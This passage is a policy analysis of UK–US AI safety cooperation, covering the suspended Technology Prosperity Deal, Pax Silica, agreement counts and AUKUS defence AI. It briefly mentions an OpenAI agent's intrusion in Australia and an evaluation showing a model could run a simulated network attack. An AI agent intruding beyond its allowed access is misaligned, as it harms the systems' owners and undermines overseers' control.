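Under its most important term, the deal becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the trade agreement the two countries reached in May 2025. The text does not define substantive progress or name anyone to judge it, so either government could decide there had not been enough.

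This made the testing clause depend on disputes that had nothing to do with it:

1. The clause takes effect only when the whole technology deal does.
2. The technology deal takes effect only alongside progress on the trade deal.
3. In the trade talks, Washington wanted Britain to change its rules on food and industrial goods, and it also objected to a British tax and to online safety rules.
4. An argument about beef could therefore delay an exchange of AI testers.

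Britain had already agreed to remove a 20% tariff on beef within an existing quota, according to TechInformed. It would also admit 13,000 tonnes of American beef a year without tariffs but had not agreed to accept American food standards, according to Liberal.gr's Greek summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

The tax is the Digital Services Tax, which takes 2% of what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It raises about £800 million a year, according to TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold*, mostly from American companies such as Google and Amazon. The online safety rules require platforms to deal with illegal content, and a British regulator has been able to enforce them since March 2025.

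Section III also affected the deal's timetable. The governments planned to set up a working group of ministers within six months of the deal becoming operative, and to review progress every year. Lentini and Adam expected the group to meet by mid-March 2026, six months after the signing, but the six months had not started if the deal had not become operative.

### What "refocus" means for Japan and South Korea

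The United States signed similar deals with Japan and South Korea in late October 2025. Neither is legally binding or commits any money, according to McKenzie's *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (2025). The White House announced in *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* that each deal would "refocus" CAISI's partnership with the other country's AI Safety Institute on "metrology and standards innovation".

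The White House had also written, in *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, that the British deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. In the signed text, the governments intend to be "advancing" it. The British government may have preferred "advancing" because "refocuses" implies that the institutes had been working on the wrong things.

The table compares what each text includes about the institutes. The last column relies on the White House summary, which may leave out parts of the signed deals.

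| Subject | UK–US memorandum, April 2024 | UK–US deal, September 2025 | Japanese and South Korean deals, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests | At least one | — | — |
| Advanced models | Shared approach to evaluating them | Better understanding of their capabilities | — |
| Measurement and standards | Work on international testing standards | Best practice for AI models | The main focus |
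| Staff | Explore exchanges | Exchange talent | — |
| Information | Share across all activities | — | — |

The newer texts put more emphasis on measurement but drop the promises to run a joint test and share information. The British deal is slightly firmer on staff exchanges than the 2024 memorandum, since the institutes are to carry them out, not just explore the idea.

Better measurement would help with problems such as the unreliable automated graders in the International Network's joint exercises. But two institutes could agree on how to measure a dangerous ability and still not warn each other when they found one. For Japan, the change may be smaller than it sounds, because much of its earlier work with NIST went into matching the two countries' terms and concepts.

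The South Korean deal also includes American trade demands. The White House said the two governments would work to reduce burdens on technology companies and digital platforms, particularly by removing barriers to new ways of hosting data. That promise is part of the same deal as the testing clause, whereas the British argument about regulating American companies took place in the trade talks, outside the technology deal.

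Either deal may be slow to produce results. Cole Donovan of the Federation of American Scientists told McKenzie that new projects might have to go through full proposal and review in each country, which could take years. The State Department had also closed the office that negotiated and oversaw thousands of scientific agreements.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, signed both deals for the United States. In a speech in Japan that week, he said Washington rejected "global governance of AI innovation" and wanted bilateral agreements instead. A government that negotiates with its allies one at a time can set different terms for each. The White House summary mentions no condition like the one in the British deal.

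### The suspension and the partial restart

On 16 December 2025, British officials confirmed that Washington had paused the technology deal. Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025) credits The New York Times with the first report and says the Americans had complained about online safety rules, the digital tax and food restrictions. British ministers insisted they would not negotiate away the digital rules or the tax.

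China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) quotes a statement in which Kratsios cited Section III. According to TRT World, he said Britain must make "substantial progress" on trade before the deal could resume. By relying on this condition, Washington could stop work at once, without giving the notice normally required to leave the deal.

Other trade talks were going fairly well. Peter Kyle, by then Britain's business and trade secretary, had visited Washington the week before, when the two sides celebrated a new agreement on medicines and arranged more talks for 2026. The United States had therefore got some of what it wanted and was using the technology deal to press for the rest.

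Work on nuclear power restarted first. At Davos in January 2026, Varun Chandra, the British trade envoy, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, agreed to resume that part of the deal. The Financial Times reported on 25 February that officials had begun talks on civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. But the newspaper's sources said the parts on AI and quantum computing were not advancing. *СМИ* (2026), a summary of the article by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, adds that the sources considered the revived deal fragile.

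British ministers told Parliament little about AI. In December a peer asked how the suspension had affected work with the United States on AI and other advanced technologies. Replying for the government in January, Baroness Lloyd mentioned progress on quantum research and a fusion company (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026). In April Narayan mentioned discussions about "future governance and delivery timelines" and a quantum meeting in London (Parallel Parliament). Neither minister mentioned the institutes.

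The deal was still on hold in May. Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary documents, describes a letter published on 19 May saying that the ministers' working group would meet only when cooperation resumed in full. When asked about the group again in June, the government said only that ministers were still talking to the US administration (UK Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026).

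| Part of the deal | What the governments planned | Last reported position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Faster licensing and no dependence on Russian fuel | Work reopened in January |
| Quantum technology | A taskforce, a competition and research | Not advancing in February; ministers met in London by April |
| AI research and exports | Joint programmes and promotion of exports | Not advancing in February; no restart reported since |
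| AI institutes | Work on measurement and capabilities, and staff exchanges | Joint testing outside the deal; no exchange announced |
| Ministers' working group | To meet within six months of the deal taking effect | Waiting in May for full cooperation to resume |

The trade dispute also continued. Chandra had hoped to conclude the wider trade deal in the first half of 2026, but that did not happen. MPs later questioned the trade minister, Chris Bryant, about it in a hearing published by the UK Parliament. In August, after the Trump administration warned that its threat of a 100% tariff was "not a bluff", Britain signalled that it might reconsider its digital services tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*).

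Kirkwood (2026) writes in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the revival was still only partial by late October. Britain had offered to discuss the tax but reportedly wanted to keep it until an international arrangement could replace it. Kirkwood thought the online safety rules might be even harder to settle.

Food standards may also have become harder to agree on with Washington. On 20 November, Britain and the EU agreed to create a common area for food and drink rules, in which Britain will keep up with changes to EU rules, according to The News International's *EU–UK Summit* (2026). The EU bans some products that American farmers sell at home, such as beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. If Britain has to follow EU rules, it will have less room to offer the "substantive progress" on food that Washington wants.

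### What the institutes did in the meantime

The best evidence that the institutes kept working together is their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, two months after the letter about the paused deal. They could do this because the 2024 memorandum was still in place and the technology deal had never replaced it. The assessment also needed nothing that the suspension had stopped, since each institute had its own staff and computers. The suspension may have hurt staff exchanges more, because the deal had promised them more firmly than the memorandum did. Neither government seems to have announced any exchanges, but there might have been none even without the suspension.

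Despite the suspension, the American companies OpenAI and Microsoft joined the British institute's Alignment Project in February 2026, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This brought the fund to more than £27 million for about 60 research projects. The technology deal, by contrast, committed no money to AI research, though the Alignment Project money did not come from the US government or involve CAISI.

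Defence cooperation also went ahead separately while the two governments' technology deal was stuck. In September 2026 they announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems between a taskforce in the British defence ministry and the Pentagon's AI office. Its aims include protecting critical infrastructure and making the two countries' systems work together. The partnership had not yet produced much, and Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the British government had published no detailed timetable, budget or list of projects.

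Even a fully working deal would probably not have prevented the dispute over British access to new American models that autumn. The clause does not mention access to models, and the White House gave security reasons, not trade reasons, for its request.

### The £31 billion

American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal, mostly for data centres and other AI infrastructure. Microsoft pledged £22 billion and Google £5 billion, according to TechRepublic, and Nvidia, OpenAI and CoreWeave also made pledges. Some accounts give a much larger figure. Lentini and Adam cite £150 billion, which also includes investment by companies such as Blackstone and Palantir.

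The signed text includes none of this money. In it, the governments say only that they intend to work together on "securing and scaling private capital". The companies promised the money themselves and could change their minds whether or not the deal was in force.

OpenAI withdrew from its part of the investment in April 2026. Kirkwood reports that public opinion has largely turned against the data centres the deal relied on, and cites a campaign in North Devon. The deal does not require anyone to report what the other companies spend, so announcements of new sites or cancellations are a better guide to actual spending than the original total. These announcements can also be misleading, because a company may count investment it had already planned.

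The pledges were probably a large part of the deal's appeal for Britain. Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, argues that the suspension exposed a weakness in Britain's strategy of attracting American investment while keeping its own rules. A country that relies on American companies for its computing power has more to lose when the US government objects to one of its rules.

That weakness affects AI testing as well. If the government wants both data centres and tougher testing laws, it has to consider whether passing the laws would mean losing the data centres.

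### Pax Silica

The United States has also built a much larger coalition on AI supply chains, including minerals, chips, energy and shipping. The State Department launched this coalition, Pax Silica, in December 2025 with a founding declaration signed by Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The department said it was not trying to isolate any country. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the aim as building a coalition to compete with China.

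According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the coalition included 24 countries by August 2026, plus the EU and Taiwan. Britain, India and Germany had joined, but critics complained that Canada had been left out. Canada's absence matters for AI testing because its AI institute works closely with Britain's. Bean considered Pax Silica the best available group for its purpose but found few tangible results, among them a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to speed up shipments through Panama.

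AI safety was a small part of Pax Silica from the start. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* recognises that "trustworthy systems are essential" to security and prosperity, but it mainly concerns supply. At a summit in June 2026, 35 countries signed a statement on the opportunities of AI. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the initiative, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The export order against Anthropic's models, issued earlier that month, had also shut out Pax Silica countries. Helberg defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, saying it was meant to protect partners from attack.

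Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. It sets out what they think they need to protect. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the text, which has two categories:

- **Sensitive technologies** are those essential to AI supply chains whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage, or whose "misuse" could pose significant risks. They include software and knowledge as well as goods.
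- **Critical infrastructure** includes the ports, communications, energy systems and digital platforms that those supply chains depend on.

The declaration is not binding and provides no money, as Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco* notes. Its signatories resolve to create working groups but do not name them. In its announcement, the State Department proposes five, on pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in important sectors, supply chains, secure trading hubs, and AI "security and resilience".

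The last group is the most relevant to model testing, but its job is not yet clear. It could work on preventing the theft of model weights, defending data centres, or testing whether a model can help someone attack a power station. The declaration mostly discusses theft, illicit transfers and disruption, which suggests the first two. One session at the signing meeting covered security for AI models and included the president of the cyber security company CrowdStrike. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that officials also discussed what the groups could deliver within six months.

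The reference to "misuse" would give AI institutes a reason to take part. Six of the ten signatories belong to the International Network and could ask their institutes to advise the group or supply tests. But the declaration does not mention the institutes or the Network, and foreign and economic ministries might set up the group without them.

Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to A News. But Key4biz reports that the EU had earlier objected to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and possible effects on its freedom to regulate. The security group is part of a package that also promotes "pro-innovation" policy, so the EU may have to accept language about regulation that it dislikes to work on security.

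The United States was discussing AI safety more directly with China. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. In September Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had discussed an emergency system for reporting serious AI incidents, though VOA reports that it was not yet operating. Neither the San Francisco Declaration nor the technology deal with Britain contains anything similar. Allies have other ways to warn each other, but the OpenAI agent's intrusion in Australia showed that these are not always quick.

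### Is it worth putting safety into a larger deal?

One argument for putting safety clauses in large deals is that leaders pay more attention to them. A minister can sign a memorandum between two institutes without the president hearing about it, whereas Trump signed the technology deal himself. That may have given CAISI some political protection, because its partnership with the British now had the backing of Trump's administration as well as Biden's. This is plausible, but CAISI already had instructions to test models, and the two institutes were already working together on American companies' systems.

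The deals so far give only weak support to the argument that a finance ministry may be more willing to pay for testing if it is part of a larger deal that brings investment and exports. Neither the Technology Prosperity Deals nor the San Francisco Declaration commits governments to spending anything, and the company pledges were mainly for data centres.

Lentini and Adam argue more convincingly that a ministerial group and a yearly review would create a lasting channel between the two governments. Most memoranda between the institutes have no comparable way to check progress. The group could have asked why no staff had moved, or raised the question of access to new models before it became a public dispute. But the governments postponed it along with everything else, so the deal gave Britain no channel when it needed one.

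The main argument against putting safety clauses in trade deals, that safety work becomes a bargaining chip, is slightly misleading here because the testing clause was too small to matter much in a trade negotiation. Britain was unlikely to give up £800 million a year in tax for a few seconded American testers. Washington was putting pressure on a country whose trade with the United States was worth £331 billion in 2025, according to the Department for Business and Trade, and the testing clause was only part of what Washington suspended.

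The order in which work restarted is more worrying. Companies were waiting to build nuclear reactors. Liberal.gr mentions that Centrica and the American company X-energy planned reactors at Hartlepool, and that Rolls-Royce had begun the American licensing process for its small reactors. Nobody had a comparable commercial interest in exchanging AI testers. When governments revive a large deal one part at a time, they are likely to start with the parts companies want.

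A large deal can also make it harder to notice that its safety part has stalled. When the peer asked about AI, Baroness Lloyd could point to progress elsewhere in the deal. If the institutes had signed a separate agreement, the government would have had to either describe their work or decline to do so.

The British deal added little to what the institutes already had. If the governments had replaced the 2024 memorandum with the new clause, the suspension might have left the institutes with no agreement in force during the dispute.

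Governments could reduce this risk and still get the benefits of a large deal by having the testing clause take effect on signature, whatever happens to the rest. The nuclear part has restarted, which shows that one part of a deal can go ahead while others wait. Governments could also keep a separate memorandum between the institutes, as Britain and the United States did.

Britain may soon be able to try this with the EU. Martuscelli's *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (2026) reports that Kyle suggested a technology partnership modelled on the American one in June 2026. At a summit in November, the two sides agreed to launch a Digital Partnership that "could cover" AI security and safety, and techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?* expects it early in 2027. The summit also dealt with food, carbon markets and a youth scheme, and left a dispute over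 university fees for later. If the partnership does cover AI testing, its drafters could ensure that testing would continue despite a dispute over fees.

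## Why safety agreements have lagged commercial ones

Britain and the United States signed their memorandum on AI safety 17 months before their technology deal, and the memorandum has held up better. It lags mainly in money and detail. Companies announced billions of pounds of investment alongside the technology deal, which also contains many more promises, although the most specific ones are about nuclear power.

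### Five ways to measure a lag

| Measure | Safety memorandum, April 2024 | Technology deal, September 2025 | Which is behind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date signed | 1 April 2024 | 18 September 2025 | Technology deal |
| Money committed | None mentioned in the official summary | None in the text, but £31 billion of company pledges alongside it | Safety, if the pledges count |
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding, and operative only with progress on trade | Neither in law; the technology deal in practice |
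| Named deliverables | One joint test | 27 commitments, a few with dates | Safety |
| Survival | In use after changes of government in both countries and a trade dispute | Suspended within three months; partly restarted | Technology deal |

Safety agreements lag commercial ones most in money, but the commercial money consists of company pledges, and OpenAI has since withdrawn its pledge. Governments also fund testing outside the agreements, through the institutes' own budgets. Even so, the £120 million that Britain promised its institute in October 2026 is less than 0.5 per cent of what the companies pledged.

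The technology deal is less precise about AI than Lentini and Adam's count of 27 commitments makes it look. In the text the White House published, the part on AI names the agencies that should run joint research, including the US Department of Energy and UK Research and Innovation, and mentions joint funding, but gives no dates.

The institutes took about seven months to run the joint test listed in the UK government's summary of the safety memorandum, and the commercial side was slower. CBI's *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal*, a guide from Britain's main employers' group, gave April 2026 as the deadline for setting up the deal's ministerial working group. In May, CBI was still waiting for full cooperation to resume. However, the US telecommunications agency announced a memorandum on implementing the deal on the day the leaders signed the deal (NTIA, 2025).

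Britain's Conservative government and the Biden administration agreed the safety memorandum. The institutes were still publishing joint work in July 2026, after Labour had taken office, Trump had returned to the White House and Burnham had replaced Starmer. The technology deal, by contrast, ran into trouble while both leaders who signed it were still in office.

The memorandum may have survived partly because it is not binding and requires so little that a government has no reason to cancel it. It stayed in force in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to hold new models back from British testers, but it did not protect the testers' access to those models, which mattered most.

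### Counting the agreements

Two texts cannot show whether safety agreements lag in general, and counting more of them by type is difficult. Digital Policy Alert's public database of technology policy lists the technology deal under "Design and testing standards" (*Governments of United States and United Kingdom signed memorandum of understanding*). It uses the same category for the British-Australian memorandum on AI safety and for a November 2025 partnership between the United States and Saudi Arabia that covers semiconductors (*United States and Saudi Arabia announced strategic Artificial Intelligence partnership*). Counting by category would therefore mix safety agreements with commercial ones.

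By a rough hand count, there are nine main bilateral agreements on AI testing involving Britain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, Norway, the EU and the United States. Governments signed four in 2024, none in 2025 and five between March and November 2026. The three Technology Prosperity Deals all date from autumn 2025, during that gap.

The count is small and leaves out looser texts, such as the British-German joint statement, and anything the governments did not announce. It also doesn't measure how much work the institutes did. In 2025 the British and American ones were busy finding flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. Still, the count suggests that governments lost interest in new safety agreements for about a year and then regained it.

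Commercial agreements lead more clearly in legal force once trade agreements are included. Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025) counted 16 trade agreements with provisions on AI by January 2025, 14 of them from economies in the Asia-Pacific. Trade agreements are usually binding treaties, though a provision on AI may only encourage the parties to cooperate. None of the nine testing agreements appears to be binding.

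Governments have produced one binding treaty on AI, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU have signed it, but a signatory is not normally bound until it ratifies the treaty.

Even then, the convention would do little for model testing. It deals with AI systems in general and their effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the 20 jurisdictions it studied had negotiated or signed the convention, but that this gave none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose models, the kind the institutes test.

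### Why governments choose texts that bind nobody

Both British-American texts are non-binding, which explains why they were easy to sign and easy to disrupt, but not why one attracted more money and detail. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, described informal agreements as the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. Governments choose them to avoid a visible national pledge, to get around obstacles to ratification, to act quickly and quietly, and to stay free to change their minds.

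Informal agreements can deal with very serious matters. Washington and Moscow ended the Cuban missile crisis with one.

Scholars of international law often compare agreements by how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much power they give a third party, such as a court, to interpret them. "Hard" law scores highly on all three, but an agreement can be hard in one way and soft in another. The technology deal's nuclear targets, for example, are precise but not binding. Apart from the joint test, the safety memorandum is soft in all three ways.

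Binding agreements take longer to negotiate because mistakes in the text are difficult to undo. This matters for AI because nobody yet knows what the right rules are. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so the highest is 10,000 times the lowest.

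Any computation threshold governments picked would also go out of date, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that governments revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months. A treaty with a fixed threshold might be obsolete before legislatures ratified it.

According to a presentation published by the Council of Europe, agreements on information sharing and other continuing exchanges can also work without enforcement, because each side keeps its promises so that the other will too. If CAISI stopped sending useful findings to London, UK AISI could stop sending its own to Washington.

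Reciprocity only works while each side has something the other would miss. When the White House made its request to the companies in September 2026, Britain had little to withhold in return, and it could not replace the companies' models. If UK AISI had stopped reporting flaws to American companies, their British users would have been less safe too.

Informal agreements are less credible than treaties. Lipson argues that a government stakes its reputation on keeping its word when it signs a treaty, whereas an informal promise is easier to reinterpret. For example, the United States never ratified SALT II, an arms-control treaty with the Soviet Union, but in March 1981 the State Department said the country would not undercut it if the Soviets did not. President Reagan continued to criticise the treaty, did not make the promise himself until May 1982, and left it unclear which parts the United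 States would observe.

That informal promise lasted for several years, and Reagan repeated it in 1985. But Soviet planners could not be sure what it covered. British testers have a similar problem. CAISI still works with them, but they cannot tell which models an American official might next ask a company to hold back.

A treaty would have been of limited help. A government can always withdraw from one in practice, and Lipson notes that courts cannot fill gaps in an international agreement as they can in a domestic contract. Still, a treaty clause on access would have made the September request more embarrassing for Washington and given British officials something to cite.

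Non-binding texts can also escape scrutiny. The Council of Europe presentation warns that governments sometimes use them to avoid internal checks, and that a text may not even circulate among the signing government's own ministries. The British government published only a summary of the safety memorandum's key elements, so members of Parliament have an incomplete list of promises to check ministers against.

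### Investment is easier to announce

A minister who announces a data centre can name the site, the investor and the number of jobs. A successful safety test may prevent an attack, but nobody can identify who would have been harmed. Countries that paid for none of the testing also benefit from it, so each government has some reason to let another pay, whereas it has to compete for data centres.

Companies are also well placed to make their case to governments. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI, puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, 14 times what the US government spent on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. In 2025, industry supplied 37% of the witnesses on AI at congressional hearings, up from 13% in 2017, while academics supplied 15%. Two business groups, the CBI and BritishAmerican Business, published guides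 to the technology deal for their members.

This explanation fits the announcements better than it fits later events. The companies that stood to gain from the technology deal could not prevent its suspension, and Kirkwood describes growing public opposition to the data centres the deal was meant to bring.

The benefits of safety work can also become clear quickly. In April 2026 the British institute showed that Claude Mythos could carry out a long simulated attack on a company network. Ministers in several countries wanted to know more, and four of the nine testing agreements followed within seven months. Britain and Australia had probably begun negotiating theirs before the evaluation, so it cannot be the only cause. But a warning about a particular model seems to have encouraged more cooperation than general statements about risk.

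### Partners have little to offer in return

American companies own most of the leading models that allies want to test. Britain, Canada and Japan need access to those models, while the United States can test them at home. In a trade deal, by contrast, an ally can offer things the United States does not already have, such as customers, sites for data centres or changes to its own rules.

Washington has preferred to bargain with countries individually when its position is strongest. In earlier technology disputes, it pursued legal rules on biotechnology patents, where other countries had comparable bargaining power, but relied on bilateral deals over semiconductors, where it had the advantage. It has taken the same approach to AI, making separate technology deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea.

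A smaller partner can gain from an agreement if it has something scarce to offer, as Ukraine does. On 24 August 2026 it signed an AI partnership with Britain that gives Britain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, according to the UK Government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* (2026). Ukraine contributes experience of fighting with AI and drones, and Britain contributes engineering, industry and research. Bir (2026) reports in *UK, Ukraine sign declaration to develop 'AI-enabled armed forces'* that this text is not binding either.

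Britain has more to offer the United States on safety than any other ally. UK AISI has many more technical staff than CAISI and has found serious flaws in American products. This was not enough to guarantee its testers access, and they went without Mythos 5.1 for weeks. One reason may be that American companies already benefit from British testing without the US government having to promise anything in return.

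### Test results are sensitive

Sharing test results makes leaks more likely, and that is not the only danger. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe several ways in which joint safety work can go wrong:

- It can make AI more capable in general, because some safety techniques also improve a model's performance.
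- It can help one partner catch up with the other.
- It can reveal secrets about other subjects, such as weapons, when testers check what a model knows about them.
- It can let one partner do deliberate harm, for example by planting a hidden backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues wrote about rivals such as the United States and China. Allies have less reason to fear sabotage, but a leak is dangerous whoever causes it. That is why the memorandum between the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources and its Canadian counterpart excludes classified material, and probably why the British institute withheld its biology findings in 2024.

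Yet in the early 1960s the United States shared sensitive safety technology even with the Soviet Union, giving it basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides wanted to prevent accidents, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. They suggest that shared protocols and ways of verifying an AI agreement may be similarly suitable for cooperation.

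The sensitivity of the information is a better explanation for why governments withhold some findings than for why they promise so little else. They could agree to exchange a set number of staff, or to rerun a set number of each other's tests on public models, without exposing any secrets.

### Governments promise what they do not control

Two governments can sensibly set a target for how quickly they review nuclear reactors because their regulators control the pace, but UK AISI cannot do the same for testing unreleased models because developers decide whether it gets them. Burnham's office said in September 2026 that officials had told AI leaders Britain expected "full and total visibility" of new frontier models, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. No British law at the time gave the institute a right to that visibility.

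Governments can get firm promises from companies without legal powers, though it is harder. Ministers had no power to make Microsoft or Google build data centres, yet they announced £31 billion of investment. They could similarly have asked each developer for a public pledge on testing and attached those pledges to the safety memorandum.

The EU's experience also gives reason to doubt that legal powers would be enough. Its AI Office can demand access to models on the European market, yet the EU's testing agreement with Singapore has produced no more visible results than agreements made by institutes without such powers. These powers may matter more for a government's own evaluations than for its agreements with other governments.

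### Disagreement about regulation

Governments that disagree about regulating AI may avoid agreements that look like a step towards it. The gap in the count began around the time Trump returned to office and cancelled President Biden's AI rules, which fits this explanation. In December 2025, according to Stanford HAI, Trump signed an order that sought to curb state AI laws and called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham's proposal for global rules through the G20 has met with the same attitude.

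However, Britain and the United States have sometimes sided with each other against most of their allies. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, both refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries supported. Their institutes then worked together for the rest of the year.

Regulation also did more visible damage to the commercial technology deal than to the safety memorandum. Washington suspended the deal partly because of Britain's online safety rules, while the institutes carried on. The deal was more exposed because it touched on regulation directly, whereas the institutes can compare test results without agreeing on what the law should be. The governments said in the deal that they intended to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", and Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* quotes lawyers who thought it could shape British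 law for years.

This could become a bigger problem under Burnham. Kirkwood reports that before taking office, Burnham signalled support for stronger enforcement and an end to his predecessor's "tech boosterism", though his approach since then has been less clear.

### Fear of slowing domestic firms

A government may also worry that strict testing will delay its own companies while foreign rivals continue. Scholefield and colleagues argue that this pressure can lead states to neglect safety unless they act together. They propose a treaty under which an international network of AI institutes would audit the largest models and could pause their development if the risks were unacceptable.

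This probably explains why Washington has avoided binding rules, since most of the leading companies are American. It fits Britain less well. Few of the developers most affected by a British testing law would be British, so ministers have less reason to fear slowing domestic companies. They may instead fear that American companies will launch products later in Britain or build their data centres elsewhere.

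The export order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models even for its American customers, is a major exception for the United States too. The administration was evidently willing to impose large costs on an American company when it saw an immediate security threat. It acted alone, though, and its allies also lost access. The administration seems to resist letting other governments share in the decision to slow its companies down.

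### Is defence any faster?

Defence is a useful comparison because the same allies are also working on AI there, and they face a shared threat and have long-standing secrecy agreements and large budgets. The main example is AUKUS, a partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021. Its first part, Pillar I, will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other advanced technologies, including AI and autonomous vehicles.

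AUKUS has produced some practical results with AI. The partners held their first trial of AI and autonomy on 28 April 2023, six months before the Bletchley summit, according to the US Department of War's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* describes what followed:

- In October 2024, operators in the United States remotely controlled autonomous systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators in Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast.
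- In July 2025, an Australian patrol aircraft used jointly developed AI to analyse data from the three countries' sonobuoys, which are floating sensors that listen for submarines. The aim was to find submarines faster than human operators could alone.
- In March 2026, the three countries exchanged drone and sensor data in near real time from a shared command hub on Salisbury Plain in England.

In September 2026 Britain and the United States fired a torpedo from a British undersea drone, the first time either had launched one from an uncrewed underwater vessel. The UK Government's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* announced the firing together with the new British-American partnership on AI and autonomy.

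The two countries' defence work has also been fairly well protected from their other disputes. On 10 December 2025, after a US review of AUKUS, defence ministers met at the Pentagon and agreed to speed up delivery, according to Naval Today's *AUKUS goes full steam ahead as partners shift from review to delivery* (2025). Less than a week later, British officials confirmed that Washington had paused the technology deal. Similarly, Burnham was due to announce the September partnership when Anthropic had reportedly withheld its latest model from British testers, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*.

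Defence was not obviously quicker to get started, however. The AUKUS partners held their first AI trial 19 months after announcing the pact. The British and American institutes published a joint test of a new model about 12 months after the Bletchley summit. A test on a computer is easier to arrange than a trial with vehicles, but the institutes also had to set themselves up from scratch.

Critics have said for years that Pillar II is too slow. *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission*, published by Australia's United States Studies Centre almost four years after the pact began, blamed vague aims, a lack of dedicated funding and staff turnover. Pillar II began with four areas of technology and soon had eight. The British defence ministry had replaced its entire Pillar II team. The partners did not announce their first "signature project", on equipment for undersea drones, until 30 May 2026,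 and delivery is due to start in 2027 (Australian Department of Defence, 2026).

### Threats, secrecy and money

A shared threat does not seem enough to make cooperation fast. All three AUKUS governments worry about China's military, yet Pillar II was slow. The sonobuoy project had a narrower purpose. The partners already wanted to find submarines, flew the same type of patrol aircraft and had data that was more useful when combined. AI institutes could look for similar problems, such as finding flaws in software that hospitals or power companies in several countries use.

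Secrecy agreements help more, because the three countries' armed forces could not have pooled that data without rules for protecting it. But old arrangements did not cover everything AUKUS needed, and the United States Studies Centre's *A menu of AI and autonomy options for AUKUS Pillar II* describes how the partners had to align their rules on exports, procurement and certification. Worries about classified information also complicate the plan to bring in Japan, South Korea, Canada and New Zealand. Secrecy also makes the results harder to judge, since the most successful projects may be unannounced.

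The best evidence that money matters comes from AUKUS. Its submarine programme and its technology programme, Pillar II, have the same three members and the same adversaries, and can use many of the same secrecy arrangements. The submarine programme has generous funding, a plan that runs to 2053 and an Australian agency with more than 550 employees. Pillar II had no comparable organisation or budget, and it has made less visible progress, as Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* also observes. The submarine programme also has the advantage that everyone knows what the finished product should be.

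Even when governments fund joint technology, they often do so separately. The Strategist's *AUKUS Pillar Two can deliver fast—after we fix it* explains that the three countries hold joint competitions for companies but assess and fund the entrants through their own national systems, so one project can have three different timetables. AI institutes, which also fund their own work, have the same problem.

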